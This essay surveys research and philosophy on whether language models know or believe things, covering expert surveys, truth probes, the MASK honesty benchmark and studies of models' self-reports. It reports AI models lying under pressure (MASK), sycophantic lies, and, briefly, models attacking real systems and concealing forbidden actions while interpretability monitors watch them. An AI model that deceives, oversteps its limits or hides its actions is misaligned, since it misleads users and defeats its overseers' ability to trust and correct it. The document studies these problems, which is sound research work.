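
| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
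|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| j-knowledge | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| g-knowledge | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| v-knowledge | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| p-knowledge | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

When asked whether models know things now, 35% of each group answered neither yes nor no. The other options included saying that the question was too unclear or that there is no fact of the matter.

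The groups were small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the computer scientists' 34% and 31% represent about 13 and 12 people. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so people with strong views about the subject may have been more likely to take part. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of their professions, the margin of error on the philosophers' 54% would be about 13 points. The 23-point gap between the shares of each group who said that models know things now could then be anywhere from about 6 to 40 points in the professions as a whole.

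The survey is decent evidence that these two groups of volunteers differed and that neither was unanimous. It can't show which definition is correct, and its answers about current models apply to the models of 2024. The ratings also depend on how the statements were worded. Fierro and colleagues left out the requirement to believe everything that follows from p, so the ratings for tb-knowledge are about true belief. They also suspect that the word "useful" led people to rate p-knowledge lower.

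### What the split verdict shows

The definitions may disagree about Llama-3 because some of them are wrong. The best argument for this comes from counterexamples. Gottlob Frege based his theory of arithmetic on axioms that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that 2 + 2 is not 4. So if knowing required belief+, Frege would not have known that 2 + 2 = 4, or anything else. He obviously did know it, so tb-knowledge is too strict, and a model can fail to meet it and still know things. G-knowledge is too weak, since it allows people to know falsehoods. A realist can reject the bad definitions and regard the rest as attempts to describe a single fact.

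Eliminating definitions may still leave more than one candidate. Both groups liked j-knowledge and v-knowledge best, and Fierro and colleagues think these two could coincide once researchers make them concrete enough to test. Even then, testers would have to agree on how good a justification must be before they could agree on whether the remark about reptiles disqualifies Llama-3.

Expressivists will say that people who choose different definitions are endorsing different norms. Their best evidence may be that researchers change standards to suit the task. Some researchers edit models, for example to make one say that Lionel Messi has joined a new team. According to Fierro and colleagues, they usually count a model as knowing the old fact if it gives the right answer once. But to judge whether the edit succeeded, they also test reworded questions, and some check related facts, such as which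 country Messi now lives in. They use a stricter test after the edit because they need more from the model, and they don't seem to have changed their minds about what knowledge is.

A realist can reply that they are using "know" loosely at the first stage. The survey doesn't decide between these explanations, because the two groups may have disagreed about how models work as well as about norms. Most of the computer scientists said they understood language models better than the philosophers did. Contextualists have a third explanation, that "know" means something different at each stage. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), the typical contextualist thinks the standard varies with what is at stake or with how prominent sceptical doubts are. That fits differences in how strict a standard is better than it fits the difference between,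 say, requiring a justification and requiring consistency.

It might be better to design new concepts than to keep asking which definition is right. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, and the philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed engineering a concept of knowledge for language models. The survey offers limited support for a separate concept, since 44% of the computer scientists and 33% of the philosophers thought knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, while 34% and 30% wanted the same definition for both.

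The best argument for using several concepts is that they would tell people more. "Llama-3 can explain why platypuses are mammals, but says that mammals do not lay eggs" is more informative than either "it knows" or "it doesn't know", and people who disagree about the word can both accept it. Researchers have started to work this way. Faghih and colleagues report two measures, rather than one, of what a model can answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes how hard it is to determine whether a model "knows" a fact, and looks instead for questions that the model answers correctly in their original wording but incorrectly in another.

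New concepts would not remove every disagreement, because people use "know" to say that an answer needs no more checking. If a new concept is also meant to say this, its designers have to decide how good an answer must be, which would reopen Ana and Bill's argument. If it isn't, people will still want to know whether they can rely on the answer. Researchers also can't control how others understand a new term. A patient who reads that a chatbot "p-knows" the right dose of a medicine will probably think that it knows the dose.

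## Tests that look for what a model holds but does not say

Most of the tests so far judge a model by what it says, so a model that holds the right answer but says something else would fail them. This could happen because token sampling rarely produces the right answer, or because the prompt gives the model a reason to say something false.

### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowing a fact as a matter of ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose that some method S uses the model to score each candidate answer to a question q. Then

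K(q) = (pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Averaging K(q) over all wordings of the question gives K, the degree to which the model knows the fact. If K is 1, the model knows it perfectly. A model that knows the capital of France should rate both "Paris" and "the city of Paris" above "London", whichever one it says.

How much a model knows then depends on the scoring method, S. External methods use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). Internal methods can also use the model's activations, and theirs was a probe trained to predict whether an answer was right. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one, by more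 than chance would explain.

For example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores were:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
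| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma usually says "BMW" when asked who makes the bus, but it counts as knowing the answer perfectly because the probe scores the right answers above the wrong ones. Yet the probe gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, and "Volvo" only 8%. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfect K doesn't mean that anything in the model marks the right answer as probably true.

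The full study used about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who made a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They tested three small models on the four kinds of question, and in all 12 combinations the probe gave a higher K than any external method. The average relative gap was 40% (equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

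On the 9% of questions, the probe preferred answers that the model almost never gives, which is good evidence that it had not just learned to recognise typical answers instead of right ones. Its examples could have taught it to do that, because the right answers were the model's most likely replies, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odd replies.

It is less clear how well hidden the knowledge was. P(True) did better than the other external methods in every combination, and it is the main reason for Llama's small gap. A better question might have drawn out more of the knowledge. To save computation, Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, so the results don't show whether the rankings hold when questions are reworded, which the definition of K requires. The knowledge was also hard to use. Picking the answer the probe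 scored highest from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Saying one thing under pressure and another without it

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether models contradict their own beliefs. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The test has four steps:

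1. The testers choose a proposition with a known truth value, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).
2. They give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false about it.
3. They ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
4. Another language model works out what each reply says about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

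If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and an answer under pressure that contradicts that belief counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has "no belief" and so can't lie. The benchmark records evasive replies separately. It measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model can be honest and mistaken.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples. In some, the testers ask the model to invent statistics or repeat an earlier falsehood, and in others they ask it to continue a draft that already contains one. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the testers don't ask for the model's belief in one of the six categories, because the prompt contains the facts. They assume that the model believes what it has just read.

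Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46%. When they checked a sample by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its replies were true. Its answers matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or lying.

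Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more often, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty. Part of this may come from the benchmark counting lies as a share of all propositions, including those the model has no consistent belief about. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more beliefs to contradict. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 50 of 100 propositions and lies on 25 of them, while a large one has beliefs about 90 and lies on 36. The large model has the higher lie rate, 36% against 25%, even though it contradicts a smaller share of its beliefs, 40% against 50%.

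Calling a contradiction a lie also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues built that intention into their scenarios and did not test for it. A model that continues someone's false draft may be doing what a ghostwriter does, which is not obviously lying. But the finished draft would mislead readers either way, so the contradiction rate is worth knowing even if the contradictions are not lies.

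### What a truth probe detects

A developer who doesn't trust a model's neutral answers could try to read its beliefs from its activations. To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at the last token in one layer, as a list of numbers *h*. For a simple linear probe, they then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

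P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, often called a truth direction. The probe never sees the sentence itself. If it also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations must carry some information that goes along with truth.

But the information may be about something else. Training sentences have to be uncontroversial, and uncontroversial truths are usually also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that a probe might be detecting one of these properties instead. Its authors had earlier tested probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which were originally trained on sentences without negations. Adding sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a test set of common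 facts lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had some training on other negated sentences.

A probe can also rely on the form of an answer, such as its length if a model's right answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers were followed by "True", and the rest by "False", so length alone could not predict whether the word was appropriate. They trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three small models. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, and was higher than that of ordinary probes in five of the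 six comparisons. The models' activations therefore carried some information about correctness, but the probes were far from dependable lie detectors.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in probes trained only on cases where a model complies with its instructions. Such a probe may be detecting either the truth or the answer the instructions prescribe, and it can pass an ordinary validation test either way. Researchers can tell which it detects only by including cases where the two differ.

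### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein say that each of their four conditions for treating a representation as a belief comes in degrees, and that none is enough alone.

Accuracy means the probe should find mostly true beliefs on subjects where we would expect the model to have them. Truth is easier to test than reasonableness, and true beliefs would do more to explain why models are so successful. The argument for requiring only reasonable beliefs is that a model trained on bad data might reasonably believe falsehoods.

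The beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they fit together. If the probe indicates that the model believes "Paris is in France", it should also indicate that the model disbelieves "Paris is not in France". Testers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence can't show that a probe detects truth, though, because the probe could instead be detecting what most Westerners believe, which is also fairly coherent.

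Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. If it does, researchers can use it on questions whose answers they don't know.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, it is raining, and a model has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could alter the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. But this would not exclude every alternative, because a model might base its recommendations on what most people accept.

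These conditions also provide an answer to Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, and people still came to form accurate beliefs about many things.

**Rewording.** A probe that detects belief should give the same result when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The evidence is mixed, and much of it counts against probes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained to give wrong answers. An "honesty direction" separated honest from dishonest activations almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of at least 0.9997. On reworded questions,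 the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, even when only a few words were substituted.

A probe may fail on altered sentences because it learned the wrong thing from its training sentences, or because the model itself doesn't represent truth consistently. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by training new probes on the altered sentences. They added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. Even the new probes found it harder to tell true sentences from false ones. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this happened just as fast for questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. However, negation made little difference to the non-linear probes, which suggests that the earlier failure with negated sentences came from the earlier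 probes, not the models.

Haller and colleagues' conclusion that models' knowledge is shallow may be too strong, because a person would also judge a sentence less reliably if typos made it hard to read. More natural changes can do less damage. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the register of medical questions, such as from formal to everyday language, left the truth direction largely intact. But the probes failed on negated sentences and on questions from a different medical exam.

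It is also unclear whether a model represents truth the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly used unrelated directions and generally failed on new tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes with an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on failed to detect sycophantic lies. But a probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them. Models may therefore have a general representation of truth that narrowly trained probes miss, though the broadly trained probe could instead be combining several narrow representations.

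Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey explains that the team has turned from trying to explain neural networks fully to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal less. As with simple truth probes, it is difficult to show that a reading from these tools matches what is in the model.

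### Whether the belief is a fact

Better probes would reveal more facts about a model's activations, but they might not settle what it believes if people can agree on all those facts and still disagree about the belief. *Not Expressivist Enough* argues that people can disagree in this way, and that anyone who becomes an expressivist about knowledge because of such disagreements should be an expressivist about belief too.

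Its main example comes from Daniel Dennett. Sam, an art critic, promotes his son's paintings and sincerely says they are good. But they are not the kind of art he usually praises, and he has judged similar work by other people differently. One interpreter, judging by Sam's behaviour as a whole, says he doesn't believe the paintings are good. Another, judging by his sincere statements, says he does. They can agree about everything Sam has said and done, and each can accept that the other's conclusion follows from the standard the other uses. The first interpreter may still ask whether Sam actually believes the paintings are good.

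Psychiatry has a real dispute of this kind about people with Cotard's delusion, who say that they are dead. One patient asked to go to a morgue to be with dead people. Some experts think these patients believe they are dead, because the patients say so with conviction and sometimes act on it. Others disagree because the supposed belief doesn't respond to evidence or fit with the patients' other beliefs.

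The same dispute could arise about a model. Suppose a model answers "Tanzania" to every neutral wording of the question "Which country is south of Rwanda?" Suppose also that a probe with a good record on geography assigns a 95% probability to "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and 5% to "Tanzania is south of Rwanda."

1. Ana says that the model believes Tanzania is south of Rwanda. Bill says it believes Burundi is.
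2. They agree about the model's answers, its activations and the probe's record.
3. Ana's standard for belief is consistent neutral answers, as in MASK. Bill's is the probe.
4. Each accepts that the other's conclusion follows from the other's standard.
5. They still disagree about what the model believes.

An expressivist will say that Ana and Bill disagree in their attitudes to the two standards. Both standards are useful, since Ana may want to know what users will read, while Bill may worry that information the model doesn't state could come out later. The choice also affects whether the model is honest, because it is sincere but wrong about Tanzania by Ana's standard, and says something it doesn't believe by Bill's.

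A realist can object that Ana and Bill haven't collected all the facts. They could ask the model to plan a drive south from Rwanda. If its route goes through Burundi, and altering the activations that the probe reads changes the route, Bill has a much better case. If altering them has no effect, the probe has found information that the model carries but doesn't use, like the tracks in the snow. Such tests would settle many disputes, but perhaps not all. The activations might affect the model's routes but not its answers, and there would then still be a case for each standard.

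Another objection is that Ana and Bill are talking about different states. Someone who believes that a sterilised bedpan is clean may still be reluctant to drink from it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state behind such a reaction an "alief", so "she believes it's clean" and "she has an alief that it's dirty" can both be true. *Not Expressivist Enough* replies that many cases don't divide so neatly into beliefs and aliefs. Louise sincerely denies being xenophobic but keeps making xenophobic jokes, and her behaviour might be too varied to explain as a reflex. But the objection seems stronger for models than for people, because Ana and Bill can describe a model's answers and its activations separately and precisely, so they may have less reason to argue over the word "believes".

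### Representations and interpretations

Goldstein and Levinstein offer the realist more support. They review several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, such as carrying information about it, having the right causal connections, or sharing its structure. They conclude that language models satisfy key conditions from each. In the Othello research, for example, Li and colleagues read the board from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to fit a different board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly.

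If this is right, it can be a plain fact that Ana and Bill's model represents Burundi as south of Rwanda. But Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have such dispositions inconclusive. An expressivist about belief could therefore accept their argument that models have representations and still say that calling a representation a belief involves endorsing a standard.

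Herrmann and Levinstein chose their conditions partly for their usefulness to researchers, which could be taken to support the expressivist. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that what satisfies it depends on the methods available. A model with a scattered representation of truth might fail today and pass once someone invents a better way to read it, even if the model hasn't changed. It would be strange if the new method gave the model beliefs. A realist can say that the conditions determine when it is useful to attribute beliefs, which is a different question from whether the model has them.

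Dennett's own view, interpretationism, lies between realism about inner belief states and expressivism. On this view, a system believes something if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in many situations by treating it as having that belief, along with other beliefs and desires that make sense together. The patterns that make this possible exist whether or not anyone notices them. Someone who thinks the model believes that Kenya is south of Rwanda will make bad predictions, whatever their attitudes. But Dennett holds that if two interpretations predict equally well, no deeper fact decides between them.

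Dennett argues that looking inside Sam's head would not settle the interpreters' dispute. He imagines a device that reads Sam's last judgment from his brain, "My consolation is that I fathered a great artist." That judgment could still be self-deception. Similarly, the reading from Bill's probe supports his interpretation only if crediting the model with a belief about Burundi, plus a tendency to say "Tanzania", predicts the model's behaviour better than Ana's interpretation does.

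Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could reveal what a language model believes. We can learn a person's credences by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Models' behaviour at the time also consisted almost entirely of text. Now that models act as agents, interpreters have more behaviour to study. Smolin and Wilder found that one number can be used to predict many of a capable model's answers and decisions, which is the sort of pattern an interpretationist would look for. But Lindsey describes investigations that often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If two explanations predict the same actions, investigators will want to look inside the model. Dennett would say this helps only insofar as it improves their predictions of what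 the model would do in other circumstances.

### What an expressivist about knowledge would lose

If attributing a belief expresses an attitude, the factual part of Chrisman's account is no longer purely factual, because it includes the claim that the model has a true belief. Expressivists would then have less to offer as common ground. Ana and Bill, who at first disagreed only about reliability, may now also disagree about whether there is a true belief to assess. Kappel's epistemically relevant facts include what someone would have believed in other circumstances. An expressivist about belief would have to restate these as facts about answers, activations and behaviour.

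An expressivist about knowledge can repair much of this loss by borrowing an analysis of belief. *Not Expressivist Enough* analyses "Sam believes the paintings are good" as expressing a belief that Sam meets a certain standard for believing it, and acceptance of that standard. Similarly, "The model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" would express the view that the model meets belief standard B for this claim, that the claim is true, and that norms N approve, along with acceptance of both B and N. The factual part no longer mentions belief, but mixed theories can still use it to address the Frege-Geach problem within one person's reasoning. Conversations become harder to explain, because two speakers might now differ over B as well as N.

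The damage to the theory itself could be greater. Expressivists explain the meaning of "knows" by saying what state of mind the speaker is in, and Dreier used this kind of explanation to distinguish quasi-realists from realists. If saying that someone has a belief is partly an evaluation, saying that someone has a plan or accepts a norm may partly be one too. A man might sincerely say that he plans to stop smoking but still buy cigarettes every morning, and people could disagree about whether he has the plan in just the way they disagree about Sam. The claim that Ana's judgment consists in a plan would then not be a plain description of her. A quasi-realist can still call the claim true in the deflationary sense, but realists' claims about knowledge are also true in that sense.

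The argument for expressivism about belief is also conditional, so someone who is confident that there is a fact about what Sam believes can use it in reverse, to conclude that people sometimes keep disagreeing about a fact after they have stated their standards. Ana and Bill's continuing argument about 90% and 99% would then be weak evidence for expressivism about knowledge, and expressivists would have to rely more on their metaphysical argument against epistemic facts.

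## When the model itself says "I know"

A developer who can't read a model's activations can still ask the model what it knows. Before interpreting the reply, it helps to see how models handle the words "know" and "believe" when users say them. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in November 2025.

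### How KaBLE works

Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, describes how the researchers started with 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half were facts that they had verified with sources like Britannica and NASA, and half were versions that they had altered to make them false. They used the sentences in 13 tasks, which makes 13,000 questions. In some tasks the model has to verify a sentence, in others to confirm what somebody believes, and in others to reason about nested knowledge, for example when James knows that Mary knows something. Here are some of the simpler questions, with p standing for the sentence:

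| The model reads | Question | Answer if p is true | Answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know that p | Is it true that p? | Yes | Not scored |
| I believe that p | Is it true that p? | Yes | No |
| I believe that p | Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| James believes that p | Does James believe that p? | Yes | Yes |

The published study tested 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, correctly judged 91.1% of true sentences and 91.5% of false ones when asked only to verify them. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, compared with 38.6% for older models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The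 models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging that the user held the belief.

The newer models acknowledged 95% of other people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's own, so they can evidently recognize that a person believes something false. They may do worse with the user's beliefs because people often use "I believe" for a different purpose than "James believes". Someone who says "I believe the train leaves at five" is usually talking about the train, and a helpful listener who knows it leaves at four will say so.

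*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) provides good evidence for this explanation. Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person belief task with ten models whose weights are public. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed only 33% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 27B confirmed 85% and the older Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97%. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B rose to 96% when the prompt included a reminder that the job was not fact checking. Across all ten models and a range of phrasings, answers about false claims were right 25% of the time when the model's written reasoning checked the facts, and 76% of the time when it didn't. Some recent models still fail the task by default, but mostly because they answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The study didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so its results don't show whether the leading models of late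 2026 do the same.

One of KaBLE's variations is harder to mark. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question was worded "Do I really believe that p?" Dolan takes this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, which it may be. But "really" can also raise doubt about whether the user believes what they said, just as one might doubt that Sam the art critic believes what he says about his son's paintings.

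### Whether everyone can accept the answer key

The first row of the table relies on "know" being factive. Epistemic logic states this as the truth axiom, where K stands for "someone knows that":

Kp → p

If a user says "I know that p" and p is false, the model has no good answer, because the user's words, taken at face value, imply that p is true. Suzgun and colleagues therefore leave these questions unscored. The axiom also covers nested knowledge. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, and so p is true. But the axiom alone doesn't imply that James knows that p. He would also have to infer it himself, and on Nozick's theory even that might not be enough.

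Realists can easily accept the axiom. So can expressivists with a mixed theory like Chrisman's, because the factual part of that theory already includes a true belief. A pure expressivist has more to explain, because if "Mary knows that it is raining" expresses only a plan to rely on her judgment, then adding "but it isn't raining" doesn't contradict any description of Mary. But the speaker would be planning to act as if it were raining while believing that it isn't, and the expressivist can say that this conflict makes the sentence unacceptable.

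A quasi-realist can also state the axiom in terms of truth, as "if Mary knows that p, then it is true that p". Even an error theorist who thinks nobody knows anything can accept it, just as people who don't believe in unicorns can accept that every unicorn has a horn.

These philosophers disagree about when someone's evidence is good enough for knowledge, but they can all use KaBLE's answer key because the testers stipulate that James or Mary knows something. A model only has to draw the right inferences from the word "knows," without judging anyone's evidence.

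People sometimes use "know" for things that turned out false, as when someone says "I just knew we were going to lose" after a win. Suzgun and colleagues discuss such non-factive uses, which one can read as dramatic ways of saying how certain the speaker felt. A model that read every user's "I know" this way would never mistake confidence for knowledge, but it would miss what a witness is claiming when she says she knows who took the money.

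### Whether a model's claims about itself follow anything

The truth axiom also applies when a model claims to know something. If a model says "I know that Tanzania is south of Rwanda", the claim is false because the geography is wrong, and a developer can show that with a map. A knowledge claim is harder to check when the model's answer is correct.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) proposes measuring a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" by the share of a model's answers containing it that are correct. If 45 out of 50 are correct, the phrase corresponds to 90% confidence when this model uses it on this kind of question. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes accuracy from faithfulness, which is whether a phrase matches the model's own uncertainty. One can estimate that uncertainty from how consistently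 the model gives the same answer. A model that had thoroughly learned a mistake might repeat it every time and say "I know", in which case the phrase would be faithful even though the answer was wrong.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested whether models can report that they have a word but can't produce it, as people do when a word is on the tip of the tongue. They gave definitions to six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and asked for the matching words. A word counted as a failure only if the model never produced it in 21 attempts. They then tested whether the model could pick the word out of four options.

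Qwen2.5-72B always answered "isolationism" when the right word was "unilateralism". After the researchers rejected its answer, it said it didn't know the word. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order they tried, and when they told it the word began with "u", it gave the word in 20 out of 20 samples. This case was unusually clear, but in English the models recognised about 11 missed words for each one they clearly failed to recognise. When given the correct first letter, they produced the word 50 percentage points more often than when they just tried again.

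The models' reports did not distinguish the missed words they recognised from those they didn't. Their stated confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance, although signals the researchers computed from the models did separate them. Qwen's "I don't know" was true if knowing a word requires producing it on demand, but false if it is enough to recognise the word and recall it with a hint.

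A model's claims about what it knows can also become less reliable after further training. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on new facts and asked them, before and after, whether they could answer questions correctly. All seven became more accurate, but six got worse at judging which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. When the researchers then trained the judgments too, the AUROC rose to 0.79 and the model kept almost all of its new accuracy. So a developer needs to recheck a model's knowledge claims after updating it.

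Part of the explanation may be that models use separate mechanisms to judge whether they know an entity and to retrieve facts about it, as earlier research described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. A model could then claim to know something because a name is familiar.

Other evidence suggests that these reports carry some information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models retrieve their stated confidence from a representation they formed while answering, and that this representation contains information beyond the token probabilities. But even a faithful report is only as reliable as the signal it reports. In the model that Kumaran and colleagues examined, the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

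Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without using self-reports. In one game, a model could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and it aimed to maximize the team's correct answers. A model that can tell what it knows should pass the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared the models' choices with their earlier results on the same questions, and controlled for outward signs of difficulty such as a question's length. Many models showed a real but weak tendency to keep the questions they could answer. The partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Newer models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally did better than older ones. The game may underestimate the models, since some were reluctant to pass questions even to a teammate who had always been right.

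Even when a self-report is accurate, the model may not have found the answer by examining itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a model should not be able to pass a test of introspection using the input alone. They re-examined two studies in which models had seemed to report on their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only features of the input did about as well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is about models' behaviour rather than their factual knowledge. It found that the average of other models' predictions about a model fitted its behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging gives the other models an advantage, because individual errors partly cancel out. Still, one would expect models with much private information about themselves to do better than this.

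### What users hear

Most users see only a model's words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' normal explanations reached only about 0.6, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In the title, "know" therefore refers to the probability a model assigns to its answer, which is closer to confidence than to knowledge.

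In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their token probabilities. People were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities. People's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these were no more accurate. Most people lacked the expertise to find a better answer, so knowing that the model was probably wrong didn't help them much, though it would help someone who could look the answer up.

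### Reporting, endorsing and inviting

When a developer says that a model knows something, expressivists can easily answer that the sentence expresses the developer's attitude, so the model needn't have one. But when the model says "I know that Burundi is south of Rwanda", the model is the speaker. If the sentence expresses a plan to rely on the answer, it isn't obvious whose plan it is.

A realist can avoid this difficulty by treating the sentence as a report, which is true if the model knows and false if it doesn't, however the model came to produce it. A shirt label that reads "100% cotton" can be true and useful even though the shirt can't examine itself, but it is useful only because manufacturers don't put it on polyester shirts. Similarly, a model's "I know" is informative only if the model tends to say it when it does know. The best evidence would come from changing what a model knows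 and seeing whether its claims change too. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the claims mostly didn't change to match until the researchers trained the model's claims separately.

This reading doesn't require introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. They mention a philosophical view that people answer "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true. A model could similarly arrive at "I know that p" by working out that p. But a model using this method would also claim to know everything it was confidently wrong about.

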